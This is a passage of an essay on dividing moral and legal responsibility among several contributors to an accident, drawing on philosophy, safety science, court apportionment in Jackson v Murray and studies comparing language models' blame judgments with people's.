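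Kneer and Skoczeń tried three remedies in a series of ten experiments. Having people estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did having them imagine other outcomes. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. For the warned van owner, that would mean finding out how often vans parked in that spot lead to collisions before deciding how careless it was to leave one there. Punishment was different, because people thought the farmer deserved more punishment after a fatal flood even when the analysis controlled for their views of the risk and her negligence.

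## Holding the organisation or the system responsible

Under the path model, we ask whether a person or a group caused the harm, but the later questions, about reasons and foresight, are harder to apply to a group. The courier's company may be liable simply because the courier works for it. It can deserve blame of its own only if it can have reasons for setting a schedule and can foresee its effects. Some philosophers argue that it can. Many safety specialists prefer to study the whole system in which an accident happened, and think that searching for a culprit often makes it harder to prevent the next accident.

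### Organisations as agents

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation is a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, an organisation chart and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's own. A manager might approve a delivery schedule to please her boss, while the company adopts it to win a contract. The company's reason is recorded in its plans and minutes, and may still hold after every manager who voted for it has left. A crowd has no such structure, and neither do the courier, the van owner and the cyclist, so it would make no sense to blame those three as a unit.

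In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit add an argument based on voting. Suppose the employer has three directors, who agree that the company should adopt a faster schedule if and only if couriers can meet it without speeding and the company needs it to keep its main client.

| Director | Can couriers meet it legally? | Does the company need it? | Should the company adopt it? |
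|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and follows the result, it adopts the schedule, although B and C both oppose it. If it votes on the schedule directly, it rejects the schedule despite accepting both reasons, which together were supposed to be enough to adopt it. If there were three reasons and each director doubted a different one, voting on the reasons could even lead the board to adopt a schedule that every director opposed.

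List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it gives members equal weight and settles every question by the same rule, using only their answers to that question. A board that wants consistent policies must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's views are more than a summary of its members' views, and that a group can be an agent in its own right. Such an agent can bear responsibility if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and can control which one it takes. The courier's employer meets these conditions, because it could have compared its delivery times with the speed limits and allowed more time.

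Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the axioms behind the argument don't naturally describe how groups form judgments. Directors usually talk before they vote, and if B persuaded A that the client would stay anyway, the puzzle would disappear. But the case for blaming the company doesn't depend on a paradox in its votes. If all three directors had wanted the schedule, the company would have been just as able to check it against the speed limits.

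### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute in different ways to what a government does, so it may be impossible to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Companies have the same problem. Perhaps an analyst estimated the courier's journey times, the directors approved the schedule and a dispatcher added a late parcel. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that responsibility also becomes ambiguous when AI agents split up a decision and delegate the parts.

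In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees study the possibility that nobody is responsible for an outcome, which is more troubling than being unable to find out who is. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome on three conditions: the person could act autonomously, their act passes the NESS test as a cause of that feature, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. If nobody meets these conditions, there is a "responsibility void". For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Both places were equally likely, so neither friend had a better option, and neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

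Pettit thought that a board could create a responsibility void by adopting something every member opposed. Braham and van Hees disagree, because the members could have voted tactically. Director B believed that couriers could meet the schedule, but could have blocked the schedule by voting "no" on that question. Anyone who thinks directors have a duty to vote sincerely will not consider this a reasonable alternative. B could also have asked the board for a direct vote on the schedule, which would have been more honest.

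Voids can also arise from beliefs that are false but justified. If the directors had good reason to trust route-planning software that underestimated journey times, perhaps none of them would be responsible for setting an impossible schedule. Braham and van Hees think such voids are rare in committees, but concede that this is less convincing in other settings. Group agency is most useful in such cases, because the company might be to blame for having no procedure to check the software, even if checking it was nobody's job. Braham and van Hees acknowledge that blaming groups might remove some voids, but they study only individuals.

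Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure that rules out both voids among individuals and what they call fragmentation must give one person the power to force any outcome. As an example of fragmentation, suppose a hiring committee splits evenly among Ben and Alice, who both work on voting theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a voting theorist, but not for the choice of a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

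The theorem shows only that some possible pattern of choices will produce one of these defects, not that every shared decision has one. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because people who know they will have to answer for a serious harm have a reason to prevent it from happening again. This suggests that an AI system should state what each person is responsible for before trying to rank them. The analyst may be responsible for the estimate and the dispatcher for the extra parcel, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two.

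### Accidents with many small causes

Safety specialists are less interested in finding someone to hold accountable. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts two ways of investigating mistakes in medicine. Investigators who take the "person approach" look for a careless or forgetful individual and respond with discipline, retraining or the threat of a lawsuit. Those who take the "system approach" assume that people will make mistakes and ask why the defences against those mistakes failed.

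Reason pictures the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. One slice might be an alarm, another a trained operator and a third a written procedure. Each has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the danger. Others come from "latent conditions", which result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. The courier's speeding was an active failure, while his schedule was a latent condition. Reason lists time pressure as an example of such a condition.

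Latent conditions are worth finding because an organisation can correct them before anyone gets hurt, which it can't do with most active failures. Reason also cites an estimate that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. That figure covers lapses of every size in one industry, so it is weak evidence about serious road accidents.

The physician Richard Cook goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, arguing that a catastrophe requires several small failures, each necessary but not sufficient, so it is a mistake to call any of them the "root cause". This fits joint causation but not overdetermination, as at the junction, where neither the van nor the missing lights was necessary. The number of causes also does not settle who was most at fault. All three soldiers in the artillery exercise contributed to the injuries, but the platoon leader was the most at fault.

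Cook is more persuasive about pressure at work. Organisations are often vague, sometimes deliberately, about how to balance output against safety, so the worker doing the job has to decide. The courier's employer may well forbid speeding and also set a schedule that no one can meet without speeding. Nobody asks how the courier drove when the parcels arrive on time, but after a collision the company can call the same driving a violation.

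Cook and Reason differ somewhat on whether accidents recur. Cook thinks measures aimed at the last step in the chain do little good, because the pattern of latent failures keeps changing and an identical accident is therefore very unlikely. Reason stresses that similar circumstances provoke similar errors, whoever is involved. Both can be right, since this courier may never again meet an unlit cyclist beside a badly parked van, but the schedule will still encourage couriers to speed.

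The choice of method also affects what an investigator finds. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts Reason's model with the Domino model of the 1930s, which mostly identifies the person as the cause. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's model draws attention to the system and to chance rather than to individuals and deliberate action. A report that finds a "system failure" may partly reflect the method its writers chose.

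### The nearest human operator

People may blame whoever was at the controls unless they deliberately look further. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this often happens when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

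In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline, although managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and the control room's design had hidden the problem.

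The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had a similar problem in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

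Elish's third main case is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's standard automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

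The operators in these cases made mistakes, and Elish accepts that people should answer for what they do. She objects to blame that exceeds their control. A few well-known accidents cannot establish how often this happens, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, faulty software caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to excessive blame just after a highly publicised accident. An AI system that relies on the first news reports may therefore repeat their bias. Users of AI systems, like these operators, can also be blamed for more than they control.

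### Who escapes, and where just culture draws the line

The main objection to blaming the system is that it lets everyone escape blame. The courier can point to the schedule, the manager to competitors' delivery times, and the company to its plans for improvement. Braham and van Hees mention the Bhopal gas leak and the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise as disasters where a responsibility void would have let guilty managers go free.

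One reply is that managers escape blame more easily when investigators look only at front-line workers. Reason notes that separating a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility suits managers. Investigators who examine the schedule at least reach the people who set it. And if Kaiserman is right about the pie fallacy, blaming the company does not in itself excuse the courier.

Safety specialists also limit their tolerance of error, an approach they call a "just culture". People will report their mistakes only if they trust that they won't be punished for honest errors, but this trust must not extend to protecting recklessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires aviation workers to report safety incidents and bars regulators and employers from using the reports to attribute blame or liability. The protection does not cover wilful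 misconduct, or cases where someone severely disregards an obvious risk and, in a profound failure of professional responsibility, does not take care that the situation plainly requires.

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) uses a series of tests to draw a similar line for health workers. Managers may use it only after a review of the wider system has begun, and only if that review raises concerns about an individual. The tests fit the courier's case well, although he is not a health worker.

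| Test | Answer for the courier |
|---|---|
| Would comparable colleagues have acted the same way? | Probably, if they also speed to meet the schedule |
| Was there a workable rule that reflected accepted practice? | No, if keeping to the speed limit meant missing every deadline |
| Is there any sign of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm? | It depends how fast he was going and how much he could see |
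| Did illness, drink or drugs play a part? | Nothing suggests it |
| Were there significant mitigating circumstances? | Yes, the schedule and perhaps the fear of dismissal |

The first two answers would normally keep the review focused on the system, but suspected recklessness would mean examining the courier's own conduct too. Without that exception, a whole workforce could excuse dangerous driving because everyone did it. The first test resembles the excuse that someone else would have done it, but makes better use of the colleagues' behaviour by treating it as evidence of pressure from the job.

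The line is hard to apply. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University, concludes that a single European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends is unrealistic. An employer also has a conflict of interest when it judges its own staff. The courier's company would be deciding whether he was reckless or its own schedule was impossible. As a safeguard, the same standard should apply to managers. A manager who kept the schedule knowing that couriers could meet it only by speeding also disregarded an obvious risk.

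### "Who is to blame?" and "What should change?"

When an assistant is asked who is to blame for the collision, it should name the courier, who chose to speed, and the company, which could have known that its schedule required speeding. It should also include the van owner and the cyclist, allowing for what each knew. It should say what would change the assessment, such as evidence that a director had seen the couriers' speed records.

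When an AI system is asked what should change, it should start with the schedule, because that affects every courier on every route. It might then suggest bollards to keep vans away from the corner, a speed limiter on the company's vehicles and a campaign to get cyclists to use lights. The answer should include the road authority even if it did nothing wrong, since it may be able to fix the junction more cheaply than anyone else. Whether a neighbour had warned the van owner matters a great deal to blame, but it doesn't affect how well bollards would work.

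A list of culprits and a list of safety improvements cannot replace each other, because a cyclist with a $100,000 loss needs to know whom to hold responsible, while a safety manager needs to know what to fix.

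## Whether models weigh contributors as people do, and whether they should

An assistant that names the courier, the company, the van owner and the cyclist still has to decide how much weight to give each. Unless someone tells it which of the five positions to apply, the weighting comes from its training. Researchers have compared models' weightings with people's and found that models and people can reach similar answers for different reasons.

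### Lifting a box together

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength between 1 and 10, which is the most force they can exert, and chooses how much of it to use. So

force = strength × effort,

and the pair succeed if their forces add up to at least the weight of the box. Three OpenAI models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and a version of GPT-4) read 55 such scenarios and rated each contestant's blame for a failure, or credit for a success, from 0 to 10. The two contestants' ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. An earlier study had collected people's ratings of the same scenarios.

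Xiang and colleagues tested which of seven rules best predicted the ratings. The force, strength and effort rules each use one fact about the contestant. Three other rules are based on what might have happened. After a failure, they use the fraction of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point, at which the pair would have lifted the box. The first assigns a contestant more blame if that contestant could easily have saved the lift, the second assigns less if the partner could easily have saved it, and the third averages the two results. The seventh, the combined rule, averages the third rule's result with the effort rule's.

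In one scenario, the box weighs 5 and each contestant has a strength of 5. Contestant A uses 20% of their strength and contestant B uses 60%, so their forces are 1 and 3 and the lift fails. The lift would have succeeded if A had used at least 40%, which includes 61 of the 80 effort levels above A's actual level, or 0.76. B would have needed to use at least 80%, which includes 21 of the 40 levels above B's actual level, or 0.53. The table gives each rule's prediction on a ten-point scale.

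| Rule | Measure of blame | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 minus force | 9 | 7 |
| Strength | Strength | 5 | 5 |
| Effort | Unused effort | 8 | 4 |
| Own possible effort | Own chance of saving the lift | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Partner's possible effort | Partner's chance of failing to save it | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Both contestants' possible effort | Average of the previous two | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Combined | Average of effort and both contestants' possible effort | 7.1 | 3.9 |

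A gets more blame under every rule except strength, so this scenario does little to distinguish the rules. Now suppose the box weighs 8 and each contestant exerts a force of 3, the weaker one using 75% of a strength of 4 and the stronger one using 30% of a strength of 10. Under the force rule, both get a blame score of 7. Under the combined rule, the weaker contestant, who could not have saved the lift even at full effort, gets 1.9, and the stronger one, who could have saved it with 50% effort, gets 7.8.

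People judged such cases much as the combined rule predicts, with correlations between the rule and their ratings of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The models gave similar ratings to contestants who exerted the same force, however hard each had tried, and the force rule was the best overall fit for all three models. For GPT-4, its correlation was 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. When Xiang and colleagues asked for bonus payments instead of ratings, the models' answers again followed force, while people's followed effort alone.

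People's ratings draw on more than one of the five positions. Effort is close to fault, since a contestant who holds back is letting the partner down. A contestant's own chance of saving the lift is close to Chockler and Halpern's idea of decisiveness. But people also blamed contestants less when the partner could easily have saved the lift, which Zimmerman would call a mistake. The models' rule is a crude form of blaming by effect, and it shares the weakness of measuring causes by energy, which gave Bernstein's dancing soldier too much responsibility. A manager who asked such a model about a failed project might find that it blamed a struggling trainee as much as an expert who made little effort.

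In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues extended the test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. All ten agreed well with people about successes and differed mainly in how they judged failures. Within each company's range, larger models agreed more with people about failures, but force remained the best explanation for most of them. The force and combined rules fitted one exception, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, equally well overall, but neither explained its judgments of failures.

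Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out how a failure could have become a success. Successes may also be an easier test. Strength, force and effort all increase credit under these rules, so a model that attends to the wrong one can still give roughly the right answer. After a failure, strength increases blame while force and effort reduce it, so the same mistake is easier to see. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found a related difference over failures when a model judged its own share, but the model they used was also from 2024.

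### Ranking people and grading them

Early comparisons used yes-or-no questions. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people about each. If the answers split almost evenly, the story counted as ambiguous. GPT-4 did best, matching people's verdict of yes, no or ambiguous on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the dilemmas. Random guessing would match about a third. The models also weighed the features of a story differently from people. For example, people were more likely to call something a cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual, while ChatGPT leaned the other way. Nie and colleagues called their measure "agreement" rather than "accuracy" because they did not want to imply that more agreement is necessarily better.

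The artillery story that Yu and colleagues used comes from a benchmark of 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. Some questions use scenarios that vary what people knew and intended, including a driving test in which the car injures a cyclist. Others use real conflicts that people described on Reddit. Each answer rates one person's responsibility or blame as absent, low, medium or high. Two experts in social psychology answered the questions independently, and the benchmark includes only those on which they agreed.

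Of 32 models, xAI's Grok-4.3 matched the experts best. It chose their exact level 58% of the time, and its rankings of the people in each designed scenario had an average correlation of 0.627 with theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experts chose the same answer as each other 86.8% of the time, and the questions that divided them were then removed from the benchmark, so the remaining disagreement between models and experts is hard to attribute to vague questions.

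Most models chose the right level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people more accurately by blame than by responsibility. Yu and colleagues think this is because choosing a level of blame means judging how serious the wrong was and how far any excuse reduces it. A model can get the order right without judging these precisely. The designed scenarios have only two or three people each, so ranking people is a fairly coarse test. Even so, the result is a problem for using a model to divide a fixed total of blame. The model may be right that the courier is more to blame than the van owner and still have little basis for assigning the courier 60%.

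Yu and colleagues also looked inside five small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. As a model processes a story, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the person had acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had an obligation to prevent it. In the better models, the probes for intention and obligation approached 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

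A probe can detect information that the model never uses in its answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers slightly changed the model's internal numbers just as it was choosing its answer, moving them in the direction a probe associated with, say, obligation. If the model relies on obligation, strengthening that signal should raise the responsibility or blame it assigns, and weakening the signal should lower them. The researchers compared these changes with no change, random changes and changes based on a probe trained on shuffled labels. At the layers 60% and 80% of the way through the model, intention and obligation passed the test in all five models, for both responsibility and blame.

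This is some evidence that even small models put weight on fault, since intention and obligation are two of the main questions in Malle and colleagues' path model. But the ability to prevent the harm passed the test only in isolated layers. That ability is much of the difference between the van owner who ignored a warning and the one whose van had just broken down. Yu and colleagues also count an act as intentional if the person did it deliberately, whether or not they wanted the harm. The courier sped deliberately, so his act would count as intentional, although under the path model, the collision itself would be unintended.

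### Adding a theory of causation

If models weigh causes differently from people, one remedy is to give them explicit rules. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a system that works in three stages:

1. A language model lists the events in a story and their order.
2. It decides whether each event was necessary for the outcome, sufficient for it or an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and whether the event broke a rule or was intentional.
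3. A fixed procedure turns these answers into a verdict.

In one of their stories, Janet's job at a factory includes oiling the machines, and she forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil it, but does nothing because it isn't her job, and the machine breaks. Most people say Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, so that is the reference answer. The system gives the same answer. Either woman could have oiled the machine, so neither omission was enough alone, and the two are joint causes. Under the fixed procedure, a joint cause counts if it broke a rule or was intentional. Kate broke no rule, but her omission counts as intentional because she knew the machine hadn't been oiled.

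The system raised GPT-4's score from 63.8% to 71.8% on a benchmark of 1,093 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.7% to 70.5%. Four people who answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 65.75%. But the scoring treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so anyone who agrees with the other 49% is marked wrong. A model that outscores the average person has therefore become good at predicting majorities, but may not understand causes any better.

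The test is also partly circular. Most of its questions are rewritten from older ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked that their procedure gives the reference answer to every rewritten question if it receives the right details. The benchmark can measure how well a model extracts those details, but it is weak evidence for the procedure. GPT-4 improved from 66.8% to 75.5% on an older set of 187 questions, which is a somewhat fairer test.

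To match people's verdicts about causes, Zhang and colleagues had to include rule-breaking and intention in their system, so it judges fault before the question of blame comes up. This is a problem for the view that blame should follow effects alone. The system also doesn't check whether the broken rule was relevant to the harm, so it could reproduce the bias that Güver and Kneer found with pointless rules.

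### Responsible, but not made to pay

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. They tested seven of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared all the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

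People and models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 67.6% of people then gave the kidney to A, while most models preferred to choose at random. Models that reasoned first gave it to A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those that didn't. Models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour (5.6 against 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7). Models that rated B highly responsible but still chose at random usually acknowledged that responsibility in their reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

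The models thus separate being responsible for something from having to bear its consequences, much as Kaiserman does. This fits the view that each party should answer separately for its own part better than it fits rules that divide the loss in proportion to responsibility. A model that treated accidents the same way might hold the cyclist responsible for riding without lights but oppose the reduced award that comparative fault requires. Accidents may be different, though, because someone else must pay for any loss the cyclist doesn't bear, and a court can't decide who pays by lot.

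The researchers also varied what B knew. In one version B knew the behaviour was risky, in another B could easily have found out, and in a third B could not easily have found out. People's ratings of responsibility and fault hardly changed, but the models' ratings fell sharply in the third version and when someone had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe. If blame depends on what a person could have foreseen, as the fault-first view holds, the models judged better than the people did.

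Reasoning step by step did not bring the decisions closer together. It raised the responsibility ratings of five of the seven models tested with and without it, but the models still overwhelmingly chose at random, so they were probably not just answering too hastily. Hosseini and colleagues do not say that the models should change, because there is no consensus that patients' behaviour should affect who gets a kidney.

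### What a reasonable person would do

Courts usually decide whether someone was careless by asking what a reasonable person would have done. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models what quantity would be reasonable in each of 25 legally significant situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home to make repairs. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for reasonable quantities and the rest for ideal ones. The questions have no single correct answer, so the study compares the models' answers with people's but doesn't score either.

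The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but varied much less. For example, nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' typical answers were often more favorable to companies and the government than people's were.

| Question | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
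| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, at least 45 years old or university graduates than to those of others. The models had to give a number without explaining it, and might have answered differently if they had reasoned first.

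Models' tendency to favour companies matters most to those who think blame should reach organisations. A model that expects a carmaker to spend only a third as much on safety as people expect it to may be slow to blame a company like Tesla, or the courier's employer. An insurer that uses one model for every claim makes this worse because it will repeat the same tendency each time, whereas twelve jurors with different views can argue each other out of a mistake.

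### Whether agreement is the right goal

There are good reasons for models to judge as people do. Blame changes behaviour only if people can predict it and accept it as fair. Xiang and colleagues note that team members contribute more willingly when others recognise their efforts, so a model that rewards only force could discourage people who try hard. People's opinions are also part of some legal questions. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) distinguishes legal tests of what ordinary people think or understand from tests that are normative by design. It recommends simulated people mainly for the first kind and considers them least suitable as arbiters of the second. Negligence combines the two, because it depends on both what a reasonable person would do and should do. A model might therefore help a court estimate how fast most couriers would drive past a particular junction at night,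 but the estimate would not settle whether that speed was acceptable.

The main objection to training models to agree with people is that the models will also learn people's mistakes. For example, a model trained on people's ratings of Kneer and Skoczeń's strawberry farmer would learn to judge with hindsight.

Current models do not share all of people's errors. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on problems in which either of two independent causes could produce an effect. The van and the missing lights are two such causes. Suppose an investigator knows that the courier couldn't see the cyclist, then learns that a van was in the way. The investigator should now think it less likely that the cyclist had no lights, because the van already explains why the courier couldn't see the cyclist. Psychologists call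 this "explaining away", and people do too little of it. The students rated a cause only about 10 percentage points less likely when the other was present than when it was absent, while most models made a considerably larger adjustment.

People also tend to treat one cause as evidence of another when they know nothing about the effect, as if seeing a badly parked van made it more likely that the next cyclist would have no lights. Most models avoided this mistake too. These results are encouraging for the view that blame should follow effects, because that view depends on getting the causal facts right. But the models also relied more on the causes in the description, while people allowed for unmentioned ones. That reliance could be a weakness when a police report leaves out a cause.

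Agreement with people is also a poor goal when they disagree among themselves. Votruba's participants differed so widely over Rick's share that a model matching their average would still have disagreed with many of them. If developers choose whose ratings to collect, that choice also partly determines the average.

A better standard is whether people would stand by a judgment after thinking it over. The experiments with the farmer's story suggest that they would not stand by judgments influenced by hindsight. Most would probably also accept correction of their errors in explaining away, so models should copy neither error. But people would presumably still put more blame on a strong contestant who held back than on a weak one who did their best, and models should learn this difference.

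People who have thought carefully about the kidney case still disagree, so reflection may not settle it. In that case, a model should explain that many people would take the patient's behaviour into account, give its reasons for not doing so, and leave the decision to whoever is accountable for it. Reflection also takes time, so developers can't ask everyone to reconsider every rating. For hindsight, at least, they can approximate reflection by showing each rater the same conduct with a good ending and a bad one, and training the model only on differences between the ratings that the rater is willing to defend.

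## Whether an allocation of blame can be checked against a right answer

When careful raters disagree, a developer scoring a model must decide which answers count as correct. Courts have a similar problem when they review one another's percentages of blame.

The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson (Appellant) v Murray and another (Respondents) (Scotland)* (2015) concerns a 13-year-old girl who got off a school minibus on a country road after sunset in January 2004. She stepped out from behind the bus and ran into the path of a car travelling at about 50 mph. The car was within the 60 mph speed limit, but the driver had seen the bus, which had its hazard lights on, and had made no allowance for children crossing. The trial judge found that a reasonable speed would have been between 30 and 40 mph, and that the car would then have missed her. Neither side disputed the judge's findings of fact in the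 Supreme Court, but three levels of court gave her three different shares of the responsibility.

| Court | Girl's share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 90% | She committed an act of "reckless folly" by running out when the driver could no longer avoid her |
| First appeal | 70% | She was careless but not reckless, a 13-year-old can't judge speed at dusk as well as an adult, and the driver's speed was both culpable and causally significant |
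| Supreme Court, by three votes to two | 50% | The driver's conduct was at least as important a cause as hers and at least as blameworthy |

She could therefore recover 50% of her damages instead of 10%. One eyewitness had told the police that she was entirely responsible.

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that no court can show that its division of blame is the correct one. Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, explained that better measurement would not help because "fault" has two meanings in such cases. The driver broke a duty he owed to somebody else, while the girl failed to look after herself, and these failings cannot be measured on a common scale. The same is true of the van owner and the cyclist at the junction.

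An appeal court can still change a division if the judge made an identifiable mistake, such as ignoring a relevant fact, or if the figure falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. The judges in the first appeal found that calling the girl reckless was such a mistake, because nothing in the evidence showed that she didn't care about the consequences. The majority in the Supreme Court then found that the appeal judges' reasons did not support their own figure of 70%. The appeal judges had called the driver's conduct the stronger cause and had also considered it seriously culpable, but a 70% share for the girl would make sense only if she had been far more blameworthy than he was.

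Lord Hodge and Lord Wilson applied the same test and would have kept the 70%. Lord Hodge pointed out that the girl knew the danger, that the bus driver had previously warned her about running across, and that the car was only 30 to 40 metres away when she ran out. He might have chosen two thirds himself. So the judges disagreed about the limits of reasonable disagreement as well as the best figure within them.

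British appeal courts have been most willing to change an apportionment when they disagree with the trial judge about which party was more responsible, or about whether the two were equally responsible. Lady Hale, one of the majority in Jackson, had said in an earlier case that the difference between 60% and 40% is one of quality, while the difference between 40% and 20% is less obviously so. Anyone scoring a model could likewise penalise a reversed ranking more heavily than an error of ten points.

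### What crash models are scored against

Researchers usually test crash-fault models by comparing each answer with a single reference label, which they treat as correct. Tamura and Shin found that GPT-5, with no training on their task, came within 10 percentage points of the label in 79.1% of cases when it had video frames and in 45.1% when it had only text. But a language model generated those labels from eight frames of each crash and written notes on the scene, the causes of the accident and ways of preventing it. The score therefore measures how closely GPT-5's answers match another model's.

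The gap between the two conditions is also hard to interpret. In one, GPT-5 had the frames and all the written notes, including those about causes. In the text-only condition, it had only the description of the scene. Some of the drop may therefore come from the missing notes rather than the missing frames.

Tamura and Shin also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on labels from the same source. It gave exactly the labelled percentage in 79.1% of test cases, compared with 38.5% for GPT-5. Tamura and Shin observe that the training anchored the small model to the particular percentages in the data, so it probably did not become a better judge of fault than GPT-5. When a model writes the labels, another model can raise its score by learning the first model's tendencies.

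GPT-5's answers differed from the labels by 12.1 points on average, less than the 20-point gap between successive courts' figures in Jackson. This is not evidence that GPT-5 is more reliable than judges, because GPT-5 and the model that produced the labels could agree by sharing a bias.

Other researchers take their labels from people or courts. *AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to act like a traffic police officer, and Li and colleagues tested TrafficRAG on cases under Chinese traffic law. *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) use written court decisions.

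| Researchers | Material | Reference label | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | 6,254 driving videos | One party mainly responsible, equal responsibility or no accident, as annotators decided | 72.7% correct on videos of accidents |
| Li and colleagues | 1,584 traffic accidents | Percentages in reports that annotators completed | Average error of 5.48 points |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,000 Chinese tort judgments | The court's ruling, including each defendant's share | 41.7 out of 100 for liability |
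| Sesodia and colleagues | 471 American negligence cases, mostly appeals | Whether the court affirmed the earlier decision, reversed it or did some of each | 0.48 out of 1 without the judge's reasoning |

Zhou and Zhang had three trained annotators label each video independently. When the annotators disagreed, they discussed the case with traffic safety specialists until they settled on one label. A party with more than 70% of the fault counts as mainly responsible, and two parties with roughly 50% to 60% each count as equally responsible. In Jackson, the trial judge's 90% would make the pedestrian mainly responsible, the Supreme Court's 50% would make the parties equally responsible, and the other court's 70% would fit neither category.

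Much of AITP's score also depends on detecting the crash. The general-purpose model on which Zhou and Zhang built their system was right about only 19% of the accident videos, mainly because it usually answered that there had been no accident. The improvement to about 72% therefore combines better crash detection with better judgment of fault, in unknown proportions.

In Li and colleagues' dataset, annotators revised some cases with unclear facts or weak legal support and left out others. That makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases in which careful people would disagree, so the average error of 5.48 points may be lower than it would be in ordinary use. Without access to laws or past cases, TrafficRAG's average error was 31.81 points. Adding only the laws reduced it to 23.58, while adding only similar past cases reduced it to 15.69, so the percentages seem to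 follow custom more than the wording of the statutes. A model can therefore be right or wrong about the usual division of blame for, say, a car door that opens into a cyclist. Knowing that division helps to treat like cases alike, but it doesn't establish whether the division is fair.

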